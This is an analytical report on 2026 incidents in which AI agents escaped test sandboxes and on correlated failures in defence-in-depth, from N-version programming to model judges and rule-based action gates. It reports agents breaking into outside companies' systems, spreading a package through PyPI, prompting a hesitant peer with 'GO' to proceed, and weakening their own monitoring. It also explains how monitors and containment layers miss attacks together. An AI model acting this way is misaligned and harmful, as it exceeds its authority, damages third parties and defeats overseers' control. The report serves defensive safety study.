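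Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had also broken into another company's systems during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to The News, Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises reduced safeguards.

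Anthropic and Meta both relied on Irregular to close the network for their tests, and the same mistake exposed both, even though the companies have separate models and staff.

### Whether misconfiguration explains them all

On 6 August, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a press report that attributed Meta's breach to an inadvertent error, "similar to previously disclosed incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic". The comparison is accurate for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

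| Incident | How the effect got out | Layer that should have stopped it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents defeated the boundary through a shared service | Network controls around the sandbox | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's research systems |
| Anthropic, from January | Nobody had set up the boundary as believed | Closed network | Break-ins at several organisations |
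| Claude Mythos 5's package (one of Anthropic's incidents) | The network was open, and a trusted public registry then spread the package | Closed network | Package ran on 15 outside systems |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Nobody had set up the boundary as believed | Closed network | Break-in at an unnamed company |

Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models exploited a new vulnerability, while Claude used an open path. The OpenAI incident also involved some ordinary carelessness. Many workloads shared one credential, and Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

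Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, also distinguishes OpenAI's boundary, which agents defeated, from Anthropic's, which was open. But he writes that in OpenAI's case "the sandbox walls held". That is too generous, because the agents had gained administrator powers on the virtual machine before they got out through Artifactory, although those powers alone did not get them onto the internet.

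Miner's third category covers agents that stay inside the sandbox but write something that a trusted program outside it later runs. The company Pillar Security found such problems in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and two Google coding tools. The PyPI incident is related, because the systems that installed Claude's package trusted the registry it came from. But the package first had to reach the registry through the open network, and closing that network would have stopped it.

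### How one wrong belief disables several layers

People decide how to set up other containment layers on the assumption that the network is closed. In these evaluations that assumption was false, and it weakened the classifiers, the monitoring and Claude's own judgement, as well as concealing the open network. Anthropic ran the evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, which it says is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Nobody was watching the logs in real time. The prompt also told Claude that the network was closed, so Claude had a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

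Suppose one test environment in a hundred has an open network by mistake, and a classifier misses 10% of attacks on real systems. If a model attempts one attack in every environment, 0.1% of the attempts succeed with the classifier on. If the operator turns the classifier off because the network is supposedly closed, 1% succeed. This interference is odd because the network layer that led the operator to turn off the classifier wasn't working.

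A model's mistaken belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead a monitor added later, if that monitor relies on the model's description of its situation. Anthropic tested whether its newer defences would have caught the three main incidents. Its live monitors reliably detected the behaviour, and the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. But a monitor that reviews Claude's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

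In its investigation, Anthropic first searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of runs that also had access, including the one with the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

#### How much the model's own belief mattered

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that claim. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI incident and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

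Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The false belief therefore explains the missing classifiers and monitoring well, but only partly explains what Claude did, because Claude's judgement would have been an unreliable layer of containment even with an accurate prompt.

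#### Which safeguards could have stayed on

Operators have a good reason to remove some safeguards during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym itself, so leaving them on could have made the evaluation meaningless. A monitor that only watches avoids this problem because it can raise an alarm without changing what the model can do.

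OpenAI tested two other safeguards from its products. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The instructions and software around OpenAI's coding agent could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the usual rate. But the instructions might also affect how hard a model tries in a test of its attacking skills, so they are probably less suitable to add than the reviewing model.

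### Matthew Green on whether sandboxing is enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question on 30 September, mostly as a referee of other people's arguments.

One side argues that these sandboxes were bad and that better ones would have worked. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped in much the same way. On this view, the incident would surprise only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sound. Green's criticism of OpenAI's security team partly supports this argument, as does Anthropic's belief that its own incidents would not have happened if the networks had been closed as intended.

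An episode at Modal, a cloud company, is weaker evidence. OpenAI's agents ran code in a Modal customer's sandboxes, but Modal's chief technology officer said that the customer had left an entry point open to anyone and that Modal's own isolation held. The episode doesn't show how hard the agents tried to break through that isolation.

Others doubt that any sandbox can be strong enough, or that a strong one would solve the whole problem. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees with Trail of Bits that an ordinary virtual machine won't hold a model with strong hacking skills. Green, quoted by Willison, raises a different problem. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left each other instructions in a shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if personal assistants can do the same through email or shared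 documents, they have what they need to spread a worm, a set of malicious instructions that each agent passes on to the next.

Messages of this kind influenced OpenAI's agents. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, though nobody has yet seen this outside a test.

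The answer seems to depend on whether an agent can do its job while cut off from others. A model taking a cybersecurity test usually can. Giving each agent its own copy of the package store would probably have stopped the agents from exchanging messages through Artifactory, so the first side has a strong case for laboratory tests. An office assistant has to read what other people and agents send it, and a sandbox that lets a message in doesn't block the instructions it contains. For such agents, Green's point seems right, and the model or an action gate has to recognise the bad instruction.

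The dispute is partly about what kind of problem the incidents reveal. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that the AI safety community has largely treated them as a crisis for alignment. They look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Anthropic accepts part of both views. It blames the open network but also says that Claude should behave well when other layers fail.

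### What OpenAI changed

In its first repairs after the July incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and required high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It also began adding two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster.

Some of this work was still under way in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to Green, an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Like the escape through Artifactory, this one used a supporting service.

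OpenAI described its later changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Removing live internet access addresses a cause of failure that the earlier layers shared. If no supporting service can reach the internet, an agent that takes one over gains much less. But this is still a network restriction, so it isn't independent of the network controls that agents got around in July. It also depends on the network actually being closed, as Anthropic and Meta wrongly believed it was in their tests.

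Continual testing is more independent because it checks that belief instead of relying on it. Regular attempts to reach the internet from inside Irregular's environments would probably have exposed the mistake before Claude did. Finding an unknown flaw in a service like Artifactory is harder. OpenAI at least uses strong models as testers, but a model still in training may become better at escaping than the testers are. Testing also doesn't prevent escapes unless somebody fixes the flaws it finds.

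The halt works differently from the sandbox and the network controls, so it could still stop an agent that had defeated both. But it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff saw the alert and let the evaluation continue. To address this, the August plan calls for staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That decision could take far longer than the 35 seconds the system needs to carry it out. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters, so even a halt that came an hour late could have prevented much of the damage.

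The system that halts the agents also has to be out of their reach. On 19 July, agents gained administrator powers over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI's coding agents have since weakened their own monitoring. If the halt system or the monitors that trigger it ran on a cluster that agents could take over, the same break-in could disable both the containment and the means of stopping them.

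## Separately written programs that failed on the same inputs

Several of OpenAI's layers failed together because agents could take over a service those layers relied on. Layers can also fail together when they share no component. The best evidence for this comes from N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write a program to do the same job. The system runs every version on each input and uses the answer that most of them give. This works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

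### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar echoes as points on a plane and checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size. It then decided whether to launch an interceptor.

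Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set of tests, because a shared set could have removed the same mistake from all of them.

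Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. For each input, a program had to produce 241 results, and any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

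Some pairs overlapped far more than average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Their φ of about 0.59 is the highest possible given their failure rates.

About half of the mistakes Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Other students checked only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

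Programs with the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but only eight inputs triggered those failures in more than one program.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections at length and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply is partisan but specific enough for a reader to judge most of the points.

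Avizienis argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. Their programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. In another study, which Leveson co-wrote, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suggested that test writers may overlook the same things as programmers.

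The critics also said that their own results were different. In their largest study, only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted. But this figure counts shared faults, while independence depends on how often programs fail together. The cosine mistake shows that programs can share a fault and seldom fail together. And many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence at all.

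Another objection was to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. They counted a group of programs as failing whenever a majority failed, even if each gave a different wrong answer. The critic Mark Joseph said that only matching wrong answers should count, because the system can detect a problem when the answers differ. The reply is that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Whether that is true depends on the application. An aircraft has to keep flying, but the 1986 paper describes Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree. A containment layer that fails closed can use disagreement in the same way.

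The strongest objection is that students wrote small programs, a few hundred lines long, for a single task. Knight and Leveson had already said in 1986 that the result might not extend to other programs. They add in their reply that the UCLA programs were also small and written by students. Stronger evidence came from a later NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The team tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

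The reply also corrects the impression that the experiment showed N-version programming to be useless. In groups of three programs that decided by majority, the average failure rate fell to 0.004%, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Voting helped a great deal, but calculating its benefit by multiplying failure rates would have overstated it by a factor of more than thirty.

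Errors of this size matter most where people need extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at those rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

### Why separate development is not enough

Knight and Leveson's students could have worked in complete isolation and still written programs that failed on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

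Imagine all the programs that people might write from a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) (theta) be the probability that a program chosen at random from this population fails on x. If somebody picks two programs independently, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs that the programs meet in use. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

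P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average over inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it can't be negative. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. On average, then, separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones would. A particular pair can still do better or worse than the average.

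Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability θ of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.09%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.012% of inputs. The model gives 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.10%, about eight times as many.

| Number of programs | All fail, if independent | All fail, in the model |
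|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.00013% | 0.010% |

When one program has failed, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, and the next program fails on 10% of hard inputs. Each extra program therefore cuts the joint failure rate by a factor of only about ten. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be about 92. A small correlation between two programs' failures (φ of about 0.08) is enough to cause this difference.

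Eckhardt and Lee give an example with majority voting in which the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. By the usual calculation, five programs would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, it takes 17. They had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so the example shows only how large the error could be.

### Two methods with different weak points

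Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to programs developed by two different methods. A project might, for example, require each team to use a different programming language and different testing techniques.

Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

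P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, which has replaced the variance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the example above, suppose that 10% of inputs are still hard for each method, but the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap. Each program still fails on 1.09% of inputs. The joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.001² + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.002%. This is about a sixth of the rate expected if the failures were independent, and about a fiftieth of the rate for two programs with the same hard inputs.

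It is difficult to find development methods that change which inputs are hard for a program to handle. A different language or team is not guaranteed to do so, and many differences between methods have no effect. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that diversity clearly brings some gain, but that engineers don't agree on how much. Engineers have to assess how dependent the versions' failures are in each system, which is difficult.

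### What this requires of containment layers

When the model is applied to containment, x is an attack and θ(x) is the chance that a layer of a given type misses it. Two companies may write their command filters without sharing code, but if both filters look for suspicious text, an attack that disguises its text is likely to be hard for both to catch. An operator needs a second layer that tends to miss different attacks, and buying one from another company ensures only that it was developed separately.

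This suggests choosing a second layer that works differently from the first, as in Red Hat's pairing of Kata and OpenShell. An operator would have to find out which attacks the first layer misses and test the second layer against them.

Different methods are especially valuable against an attacker who can choose the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who learns which attacks are hard to catch will stop sending the easy ones. If both layers have the same hard attacks, this raises the joint miss rate in the example from 0.10% to 1%, while φ falls to zero because every attack is now equally hard. If the layers have different hard attacks, the attacker can't find one that is hard for both, and the joint miss rate reaches only 0.01%.

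A common cause of failure can easily cancel this benefit. If a flaw in a shared kernel defeats both layers in one attack out of a thousand, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 0.1%, however different the layers are otherwise. So different methods help most after the operator has dealt with shared dependencies.

With majority voting, adding programs makes a wrong result more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. A containment stack avoids this problem because one layer is enough to stop an attack, even if the others fail. A poor layer can still do harm through interference or added exposure, which the model leaves out.

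### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and two studies from 2026 tested whether those versions fail independently. This matters for containment because operators increasingly use models to write, review and run their defences.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

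Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they came from different companies or were written in different languages. Among pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs.

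Ron and colleagues still recommend the technique, because majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The gain is real, but much of it came from one very poor program that produced more than half of all the failures. The other two programs in its group could usually outvote it. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, more testing to find one of those might have been a better use of the effort.

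*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority voting. They counted a group as correct only if it passed every test for a problem.

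| | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All programs from one model | 27% | 24% |
| All programs in one language | 37% | 37% |
| All programs from one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

The possible gain is how much voting would have improved reliability if the programs had failed independently. Voting over five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which implies that it would have reached roughly 0.95 with independent failures. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper, since only about 68% of the programs that survived the first filter passed every test. The comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute level, and it suggests that choosing different models matters much more than changing the prompt.

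The best pair of models for this purpose, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone. This is partly a weakness of voting, so a containment stack that needs only one layer to succeed might gain more from the same models.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Programs whose failures overlap little on one set of tests may therefore still share a weakness that other tests would expose. This is a particular concern with attackers, who look for such weaknesses.

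Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time. In their data, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models may do better. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, especially on unusual inputs such as the largest allowed values.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to a model that writes code and a second model that checks it for security flaws. If both come from the same family, the second may tend to overlook the flaws that the first tends to write. Choosing another vendor removes only part of the overlap, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem expects tools that work differently, such as programs that check code against fixed rules, to be more independent for the kinds of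 flaw they cover.

This is plausible, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It is also hard to tell whether two models fail together because they had similar training or because the cases are hard for any checker. Yang tried to separate these causes for models that review agents' actions, and found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on how he measured it.

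## Fixed rules and model judges that check an agent's actions

If two model judges tend to miss the same cases, adding the second catches fewer extra cases than its miss rate suggests. An operator might do better to pair one judge with a list of fixed rules, which is cheaper to run but often less accurate. In October 2026 Yang compared both pairings on the same set of agent actions. Such evidence is still scarce. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a survey published in November, calls it "a key unanswered question" whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough for defence in depth to work.

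### The actions and the gates

The test set contains 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands, database queries and requests to cloud services. According to their labels, a gate should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. The miss rates below cover only the 560 dangerous actions, which come from three collections.

| Collection | Dangerous actions | Share the rules missed | How it relates to the rules |
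|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 129 | 6.2% | Used to tune the rules |
| Independent | 344 | 6.1% | Written after a version of the rules was frozen, and later used to patch gaps |
| External | 87 | 52.9% | Covers cloud services and other areas the rules don't target |

The 174 rules are text patterns from AgentTrust, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run. By default, the program allows any action in which it finds nothing suspicious (Yang, *AgentTrust*, May 2026). The rules can therefore stop only the dangers that someone has described.

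The four judges are chat models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Each gate returns allow, warn, block or review, where "review" passes the decision to a person.

Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the danger. A DeepSeek judge that was shown the descriptions caught every dangerous action in the external collection, including five that it missed without them. The rules had access to the descriptions, but removing them changed only 2 of the rules' 560 verdicts.

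### Two judges compared with a judge and the rules

If an escalation to a person counts as a catch, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, about six actions (1.1%) would get past both models. The actual number was 29 (5.2%).

The rules missed 75 actions (13.4%), so they were less accurate than either judge. If the rules and Opus missed actions independently, they would be expected to both miss about eight (1.4%). They both missed seven (1.3%).

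Of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus let through, Haiku caught 30 and the rules caught 52, even though the rules were less accurate than Haiku overall.

Part of the explanation is that the rules and the judges have different weak points. In June, a second report titled *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) distinguished dangers that can be recognised from fixed text from those that depend on purpose or destination. A pattern can recognise a command that deletes an entire file system. But the same web-request tool can send either routine usage statistics or stolen credentials, and a pattern broad enough to block the theft will often block the statistics too, whereas a judge can take into account where the data is going.

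This explains why judges catch actions the rules miss, but not why the rules caught so many of the actions the judges missed. Tuning may partly explain that for the internal collection, since the rules had been adjusted to those actions. It explains little for the independent collection, where the patches affected only one of the actions behind Yang's overlap figures.

### Counting a stack in equivalent layers

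To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the joint miss rate that was measured. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each miss a share g of the cases, they jointly miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

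n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

Yang calls n the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The second judge therefore adds about a third of a layer. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.1. A value above 2 means that both gates missed the same action less often than independent gates would, but the difference is only one action, which is well within chance.

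The lowest possible value of n is not always 1. If the layers' misses overlap completely, the joint miss rate equals the miss rate of the most accurate layer, so the floor is

ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g).

The floor is 1 when the layers are equally accurate and rises as their miss rates move apart. For the rules and Opus it is 1.06, which makes little difference. But in general, a value of n means little without its floor. If an operator pairs a judge that misses 10.5% with a crude blocklist that misses 86%, and the blocklist catches nothing that the judge misses, then g is 0.30 and n is about 1.9. That value suggests almost two layers, even though the pair protects no better than the judge alone.

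| Stack | n if escalation counts as a catch | n if it counts as a miss | Floor if it counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.47 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 | 1.13 |

If escalation counts as a miss, all four judges together let 19 dangerous actions through, while the rules combined with any single judge let through 7 to 14. Running one judge with the rules is also much cheaper than running four.

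### Judges from different vendors

In Yang's data, using a second judge from another company did little to reduce the overlap. If escalation counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge is equivalent to 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. If escalation counts as a miss, that advantage shrinks by about half.

GPT-5.5's answers came from an older batch with no record of the exact model version or settings, so Yang ran a better-documented test with the DeepSeek judge on the independent and external collections. DeepSeek and any one of the other judges were together worth 1.26 to 1.43 layers across both scoring methods, while DeepSeek and the rules were worth about 1.8.

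Studies of other judging tasks have also found correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading model judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

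In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation φ̄ of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄), where k is the number of judges. Nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and at the same correlation, adding judges could never raise that above 1/φ̄, or about 2.6. These votes can't be equated with Yang's layers, because Kohli's formula measures the information in an average of votes and Yang's measures how often all the gates miss at once.

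Combining leading judges with small open models looks much better, because Hossain and colleagues found that the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models chose correctly only about 66% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. At those rates, a small model would be right on roughly 57% of the cases that a leading judge gets wrong. A coin toss would be right on 50% of them and its errors would be fully independent of the judge's, but using it to approve actions would also block half of all safe ones.

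Yang tested only general chat models as judges. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, come closest to filling this gap, but their judges graded written work instead of checking actions. They tested two "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the errors that one of these models, Jev, made most confidently, chat judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%. The Decider was built from an ordinary language model, so its overlap with chat judges is not very surprising. Changing a judge's form of output evidently doesn't make its errors independent of those of chat judges.

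### Accuracy alone and added coverage

Operators usually compare gates by their individual accuracy. To test whether this accuracy predicts what a gate adds to a stack, Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges, added another gate, and counted the dangerous actions it caught that the three judges had missed. The table adds up the four counts, so the same action can be counted more than once. Escalation counts as a miss.

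| Added gate | Miss rate alone | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an added cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge are about equally accurate on their own, but the rules add almost four times as much. If escalation counts as a catch, the rules' lead shrinks to 31 versus 21.

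The most useful case is the cloud pack, a set of extra rules for cloud services and similar areas. It cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, but it caught nothing that any of the three-judge stacks had let through. Most of the dangerous actions it newly caught were in the external collection, and each of the four judges had already caught all of those.

Yang's June report suggests why. On the external collection, the pack raised the rules' accuracy from 48% to 56%, but only by improving results in areas where dangerous actions contain recognisable text. It made no difference for database actions, software packages or a group of monitoring commands chosen because safe ones look suspicious. In these areas, the verdict often depends on intent.

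On the external collection, an operator who chose between the two sets of rules by n alone would reject the pack, even though it made the rules more accurate. Adding it lowered n for the rules and each judge, for example from 1.75 to 1.61 with Opus, although the number of joint misses stayed the same. The pack improved the rules only where the judge was already right, so a larger share of the rules' remaining misses overlapped with the judge's.

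This result shows that a lower miss rate doesn't guarantee a better stack. It comes from one pack of rules tested on one set of actions, so it doesn't show that new rules are always redundant. A pack written specifically for actions that the judges miss could have done better.

### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions by returning "review". The other judges each escalated 2 to 17, and the rules escalated 3. Yang scored everything both ways and lists five conclusions that changed.

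| Finding | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4%, the lowest of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15–0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
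| n for GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

Yang says that all five conclusions reversed. "Reversed" is a strong word for some of them, since GPT-5.5 still adds 13 catches under the stricter scoring. But in every case, counting escalations as catches favours the judge that escalates most.

The right choice depends on what happens after an escalation. GPT-5.5's 47 escalations would stop nothing if nobody answered and the actions went ahead, but they might all work if a careful person reviewed each one. Yang had no human reviewers, so could not settle the question.

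Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers refused at roughly that rate, they would have stopped about 6 of GPT-5.5's 47 escalated actions, and its miss rate would have been about 8.7%, much closer to the strict figure than to the lenient one. Real reviewers might do better, because they would probably look more carefully at an action that a judge has singled out than at a routine prompt.

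That attention depends on how many actions the gates escalate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of decisions and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 decisions, escalating all 125 test actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test real people. But it means an escalation from one gate can reduce the value of an escalation from another, a form of interference that Yang's scoring leaves out.

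Operators can face the same problem with gates that block outright. Claude Code's classifier normally blocks a risky action without asking anyone, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. A person therefore takes over just when the agent keeps proposing actions that the classifier flags as dangerous. Anyone measuring such a stack needs to know whether a block is final.

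### Why the judges miss the same actions

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the judges' misses may overlap because some actions are hard for every judge. Yang tried to measure how much of the overlap this explains. For each pair of judges, he scored an action's difficulty by how many of the other gates missed it. He then compared actions of similar difficulty and checked how much of the excess in joint misses remained.

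| Gates used to score difficulty | Share explained if escalation is a catch | Share explained if it is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The answer depends on which gates are used to score difficulty. The rules' misses contain little information about what is hard for a judge, so including them adds noise to the difficulty score and makes difficulty seem less important. A different set of judges would presumably give another figure. The true share could lie outside this range, since difficulty is measured here only by the mistakes of a few other gates.

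The remaining 38% to 68% therefore doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw. Yang tested for one such flaw, a common weakness for disguised or encoded commands, but found that two judges missed these commands together less often than other dangerous actions. The narrower group of disguised commands produced at most three joint misses for any pair of judges, however, so the test could have detected only a strong effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not separate shared difficulty from shared mechanisms in their measurements either.

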